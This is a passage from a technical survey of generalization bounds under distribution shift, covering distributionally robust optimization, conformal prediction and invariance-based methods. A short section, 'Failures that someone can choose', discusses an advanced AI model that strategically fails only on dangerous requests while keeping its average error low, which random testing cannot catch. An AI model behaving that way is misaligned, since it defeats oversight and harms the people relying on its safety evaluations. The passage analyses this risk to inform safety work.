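Here ℓ is the predictor's loss on an example. Any value of γ on the right gives a valid upper bound, and the best value makes it exact. The worst distribution gives each source example a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), so examples with a higher loss become more common. The right-hand side depends only on the source distribution, so the learner can estimate it without target data.

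### A classifier with a 5% source error

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of the source. Under the 0–1 loss, exp(ℓ/γ) takes only two values, so in the worst distribution all errors have one weight and all correct predictions have another. The worst error rate is then the largest q that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.05} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.95} \;\le\; \rho$$

For a radius of 0.5, q is about 0.38. Errors are 7.6 times as common in that target as in the source, and correct predictions are about two-thirds as common.

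An uncertainty set that is easier to interpret than a KL divergence radius contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. The worst subpopulation contains as many of the errors as will fit, so its error rate is min(1, 0.05/α). Capping the density ratio at 1/α gives the same bound.

| Targets in the uncertainty set | Worst error rate |
|---|---|
| Subpopulations of at least half the source | 10% |
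| Subpopulations of at least a tenth | 50% |
| Subpopulations of at least a twentieth | 100% |
| KL divergence at most 0.125 | 19% |
| KL divergence at most 0.5 | 38% |
| KL divergence at most 2.5 | 92% |
| KL divergence at most 3.0 | 100% |

Some target attains each of these rates, so the table contains no proof slack.

A subpopulation with share α has a KL divergence of ln(1/α) from the source, so the ball of radius 0.5 contains all subpopulations with a share of at least 61%. The worst error rate among them is only 8%. The ball's worst-case error rate of 38% comes from targets that make a few rare examples much more common and leave the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. A bound on KL divergence limits only an average over the whole distribution, so density ratios can be large on small sets.

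The radii 0.125 and 2.5 are the divergences that result when one normal feature, or 20 independent ones, each shift by half a standard deviation. A mild shift in 20 features therefore requires a ball in which the classifier with 5% source error could be wrong 92% of the time. The KL divergence between the hospitals in the pneumonia study is larger still, at least 6.9 under the earlier assumption about the network that recognised the hospital system. A ball that contains the second hospital gives a vacuous bound for any classifier with a source error above about 0.1%.

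### Balls that reach unseen inputs

The Wasserstein distance allows examples to move. Like the transport bound of Chen and Xia, it pairs the source with the target as cheaply as possible:

$$d_W(S,T) = \inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|$$

where z and z′ are examples from the source and the target, and π ranges over all ways of pairing the two distributions. A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution that one can reach by moving the source examples an average distance of at most r. It therefore includes inputs the source never produces, if they are close enough. For the classifier trained on photos with a red top-left pixel, changing that pixel to yellow moves a photo only a little. A small Wasserstein ball includes the yellow-pixel photos with their labels unchanged, and so exposes a network that computes x ⊕ y. No f-divergence ball of the kind above contains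 a single such photo.

Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between examples, including the distance between different labels. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, a ball of radius 0.1 contains targets in which 10% of the labels have flipped. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, the worst risk in a ball of radius r is at most R_S(h) + Lr. As with the transport bound, this does not cover the 0–1 loss. Suppose every image that a network classifies correctly lies within 0.1 of an image that it gets wrong. If the source error is 5%, moving the other 95% of images to these misclassified neighbours gives a target within 0.095 of the source, so the worst error in a ball of radius 0.095 is 100%. This is a realistic concern because a tiny change to an image can often make a neural network misclassify it.

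Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, ask how the radius affects the risk on one particular target. Let d be the Wasserstein distance between source and target. For the predictor that DRO returns, they bound the excess error, which is its target risk minus the lowest achievable target risk J_T:

$$\mathcal{E}_T \;\le\; L\max(0,\,d-r) \;+\; \Lambda_r \;+\; (J_S - J_T) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

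J_S is the lowest achievable source risk. The first term is L times the distance from the target to the ball, and it is zero when the ball contains the target. The second term, Λ_r, is the best source predictor's worst risk in the ball minus its source risk, and it grows with r. Setting r = 0 gives their bound for ordinary training, where the shift term is Ld.

The improvement over ordinary training can be zero. Moving examples by an average of r changes the risk by at most Lr, so Λ_r is at most Lr. If Λ_r equals Lr, the first two terms add up to Ld for every radius up to d, as they do without DRO. This happens in an example from Li and colleagues, where DRO with any radius below 1 chooses the same decision as ordinary training. The bound improves only if the best source predictor is less sensitive to small moves than L allows.

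### When robust training changes nothing

A similar problem provably affects f-divergence balls. Under the 0–1 loss, the worst error in the ball depends on the classifier only through its source error. With a KL radius of 0.5, a source error of 5% gives a worst error of 38%, and a source error of 10% gives 50%, whichever inputs the classifier gets wrong. Hu and colleagues prove that minimising the worst risk therefore selects the same classifiers as minimising the source risk, as long as the worst risk is below 1. The ball still gives a valid bound for targets inside it, but it cannot help anyone choose a more robust classifier.

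In practice, people train classifiers with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains. If the class contains every possible function and the source distribution is known exactly, robust training with the usual losses still leads to the best classifier for the source. For smaller classes and finite data, they prove that a binary classifier that solves robust training also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives more influence to the examples with the highest losses, which may be outliers or labelling mistakes. In regression, where training and testing can use the same smooth loss, robust training can return a different and more robust predictor, but it is still sensitive to outliers.

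The theorems rely on the ball's freedom to give every example its own weight. Any useful robust classifier therefore needs a smaller uncertainty set.

### Known groups

Hu and colleagues have the user sort the source data into groups, for example by label or by place of collection, and assume that only the proportions of the groups change. Every example in a group then receives the same weight. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius, the worst risk is

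$$R_S(h) + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the risk across groups, with each group weighted by its share of the source. In the example with ward and emergency images, the source risk is 0.038 and σ is 0.054, so the bound at a radius of 1 is 0.092. The hospital with 60% ward images and 40% emergency images lies at exactly this distance, and 0.092 is its true risk. Without the groups, the same ball allows a risk of 0.229.

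In experiments with linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5, ordinary training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave an error of 10.0%, which could rise to 14.4% if only the class proportions changed. If the distribution could change in any way within the same radius, the error could reach about 50%. Training against changes in the class proportions reduced the worst case to 13.8% but raised the ordinary error to 12.7%. Robust training without groups did worse than ordinary training on both measures. On a smaller dataset called *blood*, training against changes in the class proportions reduced the worst case from 62.3% to 36.7% but raised the ordinary error from 22.4% to 33.4%.

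Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, drop the radius and allow any mixture of the known groups. The risk of a mixture is an average of the group risks, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. In the hospital example, the worst group is the emergency group, so the bound is 20%, but an arbitrary subpopulation of the same size, a tenth of the source, could have an error rate of 38%.

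For neural networks, accuracy on the training data may be a poor guide to accuracy on that worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Of the 162,770 training photos, only 1,387 showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached essentially perfect training accuracy in every group, but both were only 41.1% accurate on new photos from the worst group. Because the training loss was almost zero in every group, group DRO had no worse group to improve. With much stronger regularization, which prevents a network from fitting the training data perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

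Small groups also make the bound hard to estimate. In another of their datasets, which consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 training images. Even with a separate test sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality would pin down the group's error rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

### Shifts in chosen variables

Where there are no natural groups, one can let a few variables change and hold the rest of the distribution fixed. One version is covariate shift of limited size, in which the distribution of inputs changes but P(y|x) does not. Another changes the conditional distribution of one variable given others, such as which patients receive a laboratory test. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows that even this can permit absurd target distributions.

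In their example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a test. Doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Suppose the proportions of sick and healthy patients stay fixed, but the testing pattern in each group can become that of any 20% of its patients. Since 27% of healthy patients had a test and 27% of sick patients did not, the worst target is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, which no real testing policy would do.

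Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift with a few parameters. One parameter might add the same number to every patient's log-odds of being tested. Adding 1 raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. A second parameter could let the two rates change separately, within limits that a doctor finds plausible. The uncertainty set consists of all parameter vectors up to a certain length. To search it quickly, Thams and colleagues approximate the risk by a quadratic function of the parameters, which they estimate from source data.

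Thams and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Their search found shifts of length 2 that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of these shifts raised the share of older women who are bald from 5% to 11%, and none of 400 random shifts of the same length was as harmful. At length 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points. The search is useful for finding weaknesses, but it relies on an approximation and can miss a worse shift. They also warn that the result is too optimistic if the chosen parameters leave out a change that happens in practice.

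### Prediction sets under shift

A model can also express uncertainty by returning a set of labels, and the same arithmetic determines how large that set must be. Conformal prediction gives each candidate label a score that is higher the worse the label fits the input. It sets a threshold so that about 95% of the true labels in a held-out source sample score below it, then returns every label that scores below the threshold for a new input. If the new example comes from the source, the set contains the true label with probability at least 95%. A miss has a source probability of 5%, so coverage can fall to 62% in a KL ball of radius 0.5.

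*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) restores the guarantee by raising the threshold. It proves that the required threshold is an ordinary quantile of the source scores, taken at a higher level that depends only on the divergence, the radius and the desired coverage. The last column below gives the resulting margin around a numerical prediction if the prediction errors are normally distributed.

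| KL radius | Source coverage needed for 95% in the worst case | Margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 2.24 |
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 99.9999% | 4.92 |

At a radius of 0.5, fewer than one source example in a million may have a label outside its prediction set. Without the assumption of normal errors, a held-out sample of 10,000 examples is too small to locate that threshold, so a set with a guarantee would have to contain every possible label.

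In *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024), the ball covers only the change in P(y|x). The learner estimates the change in the inputs from unlabelled target data and corrects for it with importance weights. For KL divergence, the total shift is the divergence between the input distributions plus the average divergence between the label distributions at each input. If these are 0.49 and 0.01, a single ball covering both needs a radius of 0.5 and a margin of 4.92 standard deviations. Handling the two parts separately needs a margin of only 2.24 standard deviations if the errors have the same spread for every input.

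The usual difficulties with density ratios remain. In the same example, Ai and Ren's theorem allows the guaranteed coverage to fall by about 0.7 times the average error in the estimated weights, so an average error of 0.1 could reduce coverage by seven percentage points. A variant of their method is less sensitive, because its loss of coverage depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in a second estimate. Neither version can estimate the label radius without target labels. In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied, most of the large drops in accuracy came from changes in the labelling rule, which this radius has to cover.

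### Choosing the radius

Much of the theory sets the radius according to the sample size. Li and colleagues note that most earlier bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the data grow. A ball that shrinks this way protects against sampling error but not against a lasting shift. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with several and tunes them by simulation. The method draws samples from a range of candidate distributions and computes how large the set around each sample must be to contain the distribution that produced the sample. The resulting sets are better shaped, but they are still designed for sampling error.

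Cauchois and colleagues use differences within the source as a guide to future shifts. Their method looks for regions of the input space that contain at least a given share of the held-out data and have poor coverage, then chooses a radius large enough to restore coverage there. They argue that future data could shift by as much as these regions already differ from the whole. They call this a heuristic, and a hospital using it would get no warning about patients unlike any it has treated.

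Outside knowledge can fill part of the gap. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses historical data or expert judgement about how much each feature tends to shift to set the cost of moving it. For a numerical feature, the cost per unit is −ln(1 − p)/u if the shift stays within u units with probability p. If experts are 95% sure that patients' ages will shift by no more than 10 years, the cost is 0.3 per year, compared with 1.5 if they are equally sure of no more than 2 years. The method performed well in experiments even when the estimates were imprecise, although the formula assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution.

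One can also choose the radius by checking how often the computed worst-case loss covers (is at least as large as) the average loss on separate batches of data, as *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does. When all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a Wasserstein radius of 1 includes every possible distribution, so for the paper's ordering problem the search can always reach full coverage, if necessary by choosing the most conservative bound. The paper distinguishes covering a batch average from covering the true mean. The check is also informative only if the batches contain shifts like the one the learner will face.

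Li and colleagues study what to do when the shift from source to target is only partly known. DRO can use the distance to the target as its radius if that distance is known, even without knowing the direction. When the direction is known but the distance may be much larger than expected, they find that an alternative called robust satisficing can give a tighter bound. This method fixes an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed that level as the target moves away from the source. Simulations of a shop that must order two products before it knows the demand supported this comparison.

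### Failures that someone can choose

The worst case matters most when someone chooses the shift, as spammers do. A typical guarantee from learning theory covers a share 1 − ε of cases and treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes that, for safety, the worst case is an advanced AI model that can strategically control where it fails.

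Suppose one request in 10,000 gives a model the opportunity to do serious harm, and the model has an average failure rate of 0.01%. If its failures are random, it fails on a dangerous request about once in 100 million requests. If it can choose when to fail, it can fail on every dangerous request and no others, with the same average failure rate. Here α = ε, so the bound min(1, ε/α) equals 1. A test on 1,000 random requests would probably find no failures in either case. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% on the dangerous requests, without knowing which they are, requires an average rate of at most one in a million.

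Training the model further on requests it receives in use reduces the difference between source and target, but UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda notes that this still bounds only the average error, so individual errors can occur. The agenda lists restricting what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases as an open problem. The alignment team also suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect on its own. This dilutes a failure that appears in a few outputs, but it does not help if the model fails every time on the request it has chosen.

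## Bounds from several training environments

A robust learner has to choose how large a shift to guard against, and data from several environments give more evidence about that than data from one. If a classifier's error rate varies between 3% and 9% across 20 hospitals, this suggests what to expect at another hospital, provided that the new hospital is connected to the first 20 in some way. Theorists have assumed two kinds of connection. The first is that all the hospitals, including the new one, are random draws from the same population, which leads to bounds for typical new environments. The second is that some relation between features and labels is invariant, meaning that it is the same in every environment, however extreme. Bounds based on an invariant relation would also cover very unusual environments, but the learner has to find out which relation is invariant.

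### Environments drawn at random

In the setting that Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2011, n training environments are drawn at random from a distribution over environments, and m labelled examples are then drawn from each. The target environment is another draw from the same distribution. The goal is to bound R̄(h), the average risk of a predictor h over new environments.

As in the earlier example of a classifier tried at 20 hospitals, more X-rays from the same hospitals do not help. Even if we know a finished classifier's exact risk at each of 20 randomly drawn hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees with 95% confidence that the average of those risks is within 0.30 of R̄(h). Reducing that margin to 0.10 at the same confidence requires 185 hospitals.

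A learner that also trains on these hospitals has to allow for overfitting, both to the X-rays and to the hospitals. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$\bar R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R̂(h) is the average training loss and 𝓡ₖ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on k examples and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With 20 hospitals, 5,000 X-rays from each and δ = 0.025, the fourth term is 0.014 and the last is 0.99, so the bound is nearly vacuous before we add the complexity of the class. Reducing the last term to 0.05 would take about 7,900 hospitals. Some of this is due to looseness in the proof, since the margin for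 a single fixed classifier was 0.30.

The bound requires many environments partly because it assumes little about them. Both the inputs and the labelling rule may change from one hospital to the next, and the bound has no term for the distance between hospitals. The theorem requires only that the new hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals.

### Guarantees for most environments

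Because an average can hide a few hospitals with very high risk, Li and colleagues convert their bound into one for most hospitals using Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. If the risk has standard deviation s across environments, then in a share 1 − κ of them it is at most

$$\bar R(h) + s\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}$$

If the average risk is 5% and s is 5 percentage points, the risk is at most 20% in nine out of ten hospitals. Without a limit on s, the average guarantees only that the risk is at most 50% in the same share of hospitals. But s is unknown, and Li and colleagues warn that a small variance among the training environments does not necessarily mean a small variance in the population.

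Eastwood and colleagues (2022) instead proposed training directly for a quantile of the risk. The user chooses a share of environments, such as 90%, and the learner looks for the predictor whose risk in that share of environments has the lowest upper limit. This is a compromise between the average and the worst case, and the three criteria can favour different classifiers:

| Risk across a population of hospitals | Average | 90% quantile | Worst case |
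|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at 85 of 100 hospitals, 40% at 15 | 7.7% | 40% | 40% |
| 8% at 95 of 100 hospitals, 50% at 5 | 10.1% | 8% | 50% |
| 20% at every hospital | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first classifier has the best average, the second has the best 90% quantile and the third has the best worst case. As the chosen share approaches 100%, the quantile approaches the worst case. Below 100%, the user gives up any limit on the risk at some hospitals, which for the second classifier are the remaining 5%.

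High quantiles also take more environments to estimate. If a finished classifier has a risk of at most 8% at each of 29 randomly drawn hospitals, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its risk is at most 8% at 90% or more of all hospitals. To conclude the same about 99% or more of hospitals, we need to test it at 299.

These counts apply to a classifier trained without using the 29 or 299 hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study a learner that uses the same environments to choose its classifier. The learner returns the predictor with the lowest maximum estimated risk across the training environments. They assume some predictor in the class has a risk somewhat below a threshold τ in every environment. This resembles the assumption of a low joint error λ, but it covers all environments at once, and τ can be as high as 30%.

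How many environments the learner needs depends on how freely the class can do well in some environments and badly in others. Take a set of hospitals, and suppose that for every way of dividing it in two, some predictor has a risk clearly below τ in one part and above τ in the other. Good results at some of these hospitals then imply nothing about the rest. Dwork and colleagues call the size of the largest such set the domain shattering dimension, d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments in which the learner's risk exceeds τ is at most of the order of

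$$\frac{d\,\ln^2 n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of hospitals therefore roughly halves the share without a guarantee. In Li and colleagues' bound, halving the last term takes four times as many hospitals. The faster rate comes from the assumption that one predictor does well everywhere. The proof uses that assumption only to show that the returned predictor does well in every training environment, which the learner can check on its own data.

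The domain shattering dimension is at most about the VC dimension times a logarithmic factor, but it can be much smaller. Dwork and colleagues show that it is 1 if all the environments are similar enough under a modified H-divergence. There is no obvious way to compute it for a large neural network and a varied population of hospitals. That leaves the bound based on the VC dimension, which would require an unrealistic number of hospitals.

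### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Ordinary training on several environments pools all the data and minimises the average error. Researchers have proposed many alternatives that use the environment labels, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) found that none of those they tested reliably beat ordinary training on DomainBed, their suite of benchmarks. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of Li and colleagues' paper, offers a theoretical reason. It compares an upper bound on the excess risk of ordinary training with a lower bound for the best possible method. Excess risk is again relative to the best predictor in the class, now on average over new environments.

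Under covariate shift, all environments share one labelling rule. With n environments and m examples from each, the excess risk of ordinary training is then at most of the order of 1/√(mn) + 1/√n, and no method can improve on this rate for every distribution over environments. The proof combines two extreme cases. In one, all environments are identical, so the learner has mn ordinary examples. In the other, each environment consists of a single example repeated m times, so the learner has only n different examples and more data per environment does not help. Which case applies is not known in advance, so the learner has to do well in both.

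Gouk and colleagues then narrow the assumption in two ways. If no two environments differ by more than σ, measured by a distance such as the discrepancy, the excess risk of ordinary training is at most a complexity term plus σ, even with very few environments. In that situation their lower bound for any method contains a term of about σ/4, which leaves room for a constant-factor improvement. If density ratios between environments never exceed ρ, the excess risk is at most a complexity term plus (ρ − 1) times the training error. A classifier with no training errors then needs enough data, but the data can all come from one environment, such as a single hospital. With ρ = 4 and a training error of 3%, the extra term is nine percentage points.

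These lower bounds concern the hardest distribution that each assumption allows, and real hospitals do not each supply a single X-ray repeated many times. A method that relies on correct knowledge about a particular problem can still do better. For example, if environments differ only by rotations of the image, choosing a class of models that ignore rotation makes σ small. But Gouk and colleagues point out that every model in the class must have this property. The learner cannot get the guarantee by using the training data to pick out the models that seem to have it.

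Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, drop the shared labelling rule. In their construction, each environment draws its own labels at random for a fixed set of inputs, and the best single classifier predicts each input's most common label across environments. Even with unlimited data from every training environment, the excess risk of any method is at least of the order of

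$$\min\left\{\frac{V}{n\,b},\;\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right\}$$

where V is the number of inputs, which can be as large as the VC dimension, and b measures how lopsided the labels are across environments. Suppose 55% of hospitals count a certain shadow as pneumonia and 45% do not, so that b is 0.1. A million X-rays from one hospital reveal only that hospital's convention. In a sample of 21 hospitals, the minority convention comes out ahead about a third of the time.

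When labels are this inconsistent, guaranteeing a small excess risk ε requires a number of environments proportional to 1/ε², and each of the seven datasets in DomainBed has at most six environments. In a related result, *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) proves a lower bound on the error and shows that, under some conditions, minimising the average training error is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, without any estimate of the discrepancy between source and target.

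Wang and colleagues also trained nine methods on up to 192 environments made from Colored MNIST, a variant of the MNIST digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label more often in some environments than in others. In the test environment, colour did not help predict the label, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. Ordinary training reached 67.0% with four environments, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192.

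This was a favourable case for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues drew the agreement rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so colour became nearly useless once the learner pooled many environments. The test rate of 50% was also in the middle of the training range. Pooling would help much less if colour agreed with the label in every training environment and disagreed in the target.

### Relations that hold in every environment

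The original version of Colored MNIST has that structure. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the target. A classifier that uses colour alone has error rates of 10%, 20% and 90%, while one that uses shape alone has an error rate of 25% in all three. Ordinary training and training against the worst mixture of the two training environments both favour colour, because its highest training error, 20%, is below the 25% for shape.

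Some bounds assume that the target is a mixture of the training environments. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) derive one such bound and argue that the assumption generally holds, because a mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that approximation relies on choosing the components of the mixture, and here the components are fixed by the training environments. For example, no mixture of the two training environments in Colored MNIST has an agreement rate below 80%.

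A combination of the training environments can match the target if the weights may be negative. Eight times the 80% environment minus seven times the 90% environment gives a rate of 640% − 630% = 10%, which is the target's rate. The same weights give the colour classifier an error of 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, while the shape classifier stays at 0.25. The learner still has to choose how negative the weights may be, and this limit plays the same role as a radius. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* studies a game in which an opponent keeps presenting new distributions of this kind. In this game, extrapolation is much harder than interpolation computationally, but not in the amount of data it needs. Ordinary training, sometimes with added noise, is optimal in the worst case for both.

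Invariance would remove the need for a radius. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to look for it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The learner computes features Φ(x) from the input and puts a classifier β on top. It minimises the average risk, but only over features for which the same β is the best possible classifier in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\beta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} R_e(\beta\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'} R_e(\beta'\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

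In Colored MNIST, colour fails this condition because the best prediction from a red image is a probability of 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. This difference matters only if the loss depends on probabilities, since "follow the colour" is the best yes-or-no rule in both environments. Shape satisfies the condition, with a probability of 0.75 everywhere. If we knew that shape was the invariant feature, the bound would be exactly 25% for any target colours. However, the error in familiar environments would be higher than with colour, which gives 15% on average.

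The learner, however, can infer what is invariant only from the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments it needs. In their model, each input is a function of two groups of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the d environmental features correlate with the label in a way that varies by environment. Given the label, all features follow normal distributions, and the learner has unlimited data from each training environment.

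If the input is a linear function of the features and the learner uses linear features, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it relies on environmental features. For example, suppose two properties of the scanner affect each X-ray, both with variance 1. At one hospital, their means are 2 and 1 for images with pneumonia and −2 and −1 for images without it. At another, the means are 1 and 2 with pneumonia and −1 and −2 without it. The sum of the two properties has a mean of 3 or −3 at both hospitals, so it looks invariant, and it predicts pneumonia with 98.3% accuracy. At a third hospital, where the signs are reversed, its accuracy is 1.7%.

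If the training data had included a hospital where both means were 1, the sum would have had a mean of 2 there, and the learner would have rejected it. Each environment adds one equation that the weights of a false invariant must satisfy, and d weights can generally satisfy d equations but not d + 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are environments. They also prove that with d or fewer environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

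The problem is worse for nonlinear predictors, for which Arjovsky and colleagues had left a guarantee to future work. The usual training objective replaces the strict condition with a penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can nearly minimise this objective and agree with the best invariant predictor on almost all training data, but still fail to be invariant in new environments. If the means of those environments are far enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations are also reversed, its accuracy is close to zero.

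The construction uses the fact that nearly all samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie in a thin shell around the mean. A flexible predictor can ignore the environmental features inside the shells of the training environments and depend on them everywhere else. Like the grue hypothesis, it fits all the evidence so far but fails on new cases. More data from the same environments would not help detect this failure, because the result already assumes unlimited data. The training environments would have to cover most of the space of possible environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the method would then have little advantage over ordinary training.

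How much the environments differ may matter as much as their number. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, object that a shortage of environments cannot explain why ordinary training sometimes works well with only a few. They trained models on pairs of Colored MNIST environments and report that models did better in the unseen environment when color agreed with the label 90% and 50% of the time than when it agreed 90% and 80% of the time. This may be because the average agreement is 85% in the 90%/80% pair but 70% in the 90%/50% pair. Shape is 75% accurate, so relying on it gives higher training accuracy than color only in the 90%/50% pair. The benefit depends on the useless feature becoming unreliable on average, which a large difference between environments does not guarantee.

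### The expansion function

In practice, a feature is seldom perfectly invariant. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes a limit on how much a feature's variation can grow outside the training environments. A feature's variation is the largest distance between its distributions in any two environments for the same label. Its informativeness is the average, over pairs of labels, of the smallest distance between its distributions for the two labels in any training environment.

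The assumption is that for every feature φ with at least a chosen informativeness,

$$V_{\text{all}}(\varphi) \;\le\; s\big(V_{\text{train}}(\varphi)\big)$$

where V_train is the variation across the training environments and V_all is the variation across all environments, including unseen ones. The function s is the expansion function. It must be increasing, at least as large as its argument, and it must approach 0 as the training variation does. A feature that is informative and perfectly stable in training is therefore stable everywhere.

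Ye and colleagues bound the gap between the highest risk in any environment and the highest risk in training. If the model ends in a linear layer, the gap is at most a constant times s(V_train), where V_train is now the largest variation of any normalised linear combination of the model's features. For other models, the bound is a constant times s(V_train) raised to the power α²/(α + d)², where d is the number of features and α describes how quickly the tails of their distributions fall off. If α equals d, the power is 1/4, so an s(V_train) of 0.05 becomes 0.47 before it is multiplied by the constant. For normal distributions α can be very large, which brings the power close to 1. They also prove that in some problems the gap is at least a constant times s(V_train), so any general bound must depend on s to some extent.

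In Colored MNIST, using total variation as the distance, colour has a variation of 0.1 across the two training environments and 0.8 once we include the target. The expansion function must therefore satisfy s(0.1) ≥ 0.8. Shape has a variation of 0 in both cases. Any informativeness threshold high enough to exclude colour also excludes shape, because colour's informativeness in training is 0.6 and shape's is 0.5.

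A learner that has not seen the target cannot know any of this. If the unseen environments all had agreement rates between 80% and 90%, s(0.1) could be 0.1, and the training data would be the same. The learner can hold out one environment and measure how much each feature's variation grows when that environment is added back. This gives only a lower limit on s, because further environments can increase the variation but not reduce it. An expansion function may not exist. In an example from Ye and colleagues, every training image with label 0 has a red background and every one with label 1 has a blue background, while the unseen environments reverse the colours. For each label, background colour has no variation in training but changes completely in the unseen environments.

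The bound is therefore valid and, for linear last layers, of the right order, but it cannot be estimated. It can still guide model selection, which does not require s. Ye and colleagues favour models with high validation accuracy and low variation across the training environments. In their benchmark tests, models chosen this way were more accurate in unseen environments than models chosen by validation accuracy alone.

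### When source data are enough

The example with red and blue backgrounds also shows what kind of data would settle the matter. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, work this out for one source and one target. The learner has a collection of feature maps, such as "look only at shape" and "look only at colour", and classifies a target input by the labels of the nearest source examples after applying a map. They assume that at least one map in the collection has three properties:

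- It preserves the source, so using only its features does not raise the lowest achievable source risk.
- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Source and target inputs that it places close together have the same correct label.

This does not require the original inputs to overlap or the discrepancy to be small. If the learner knew which map to use, enough source data would bring its target risk arbitrarily close to the minimum. The difficulty is identifying the map, which depends on which properties it can test with the available data.

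Suppose that shape always determines the label in both source and target. If background colour matches the label in only 90% of source images, using colour alone raises the source risk, so labelled source data are enough to reject the colour map. If colour matches the label in every source image but the target backgrounds are green, source data cannot separate the colour map from the shape map. Unlabelled target images can, because the colour map places them far from every source image. If the target backgrounds are red and blue but each colour now goes with the opposite label, both maps fit the source labels and place target images near source images, so the learner needs target labels. One label is enough in this extreme case, because the colour map misclassifies every target image.

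Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these examples are representative. Source data are enough if every map that preserves the source also has the other two properties. If some map that preserves the source lacks either property, then for any learner that succeeds on the original problem, there is another problem with almost identical source data on which the learner's excess target risk is above 1/4 with probability at least 1/4, for arbitrarily large samples. If the learner also has unlabelled target inputs, the condition is that every map with the first two properties also has the third. The learner cannot check either condition without target labels, because the third property depends on how the target is labelled.

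When the learner needs target labels, it can use them only to choose among the maps and do the rest of its training on source data. The number of labels required for an excess risk of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε² and to a measure of the richness of the collection of maps. For maps that select K out of D measurements, this measure is at most K log D, so going from a thousand candidate measurements to a million only doubles this bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not say how many source examples are enough, so a hospital could not turn the theorem into a numerical bound. But the labels used to choose the map also give evidence about whether any map works. If classifiers based on colour and on shape both misclassify many of the labelled target images, the hospital learns that neither is the feature it assumed to exist.

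## Bounds from a simple labelling rule

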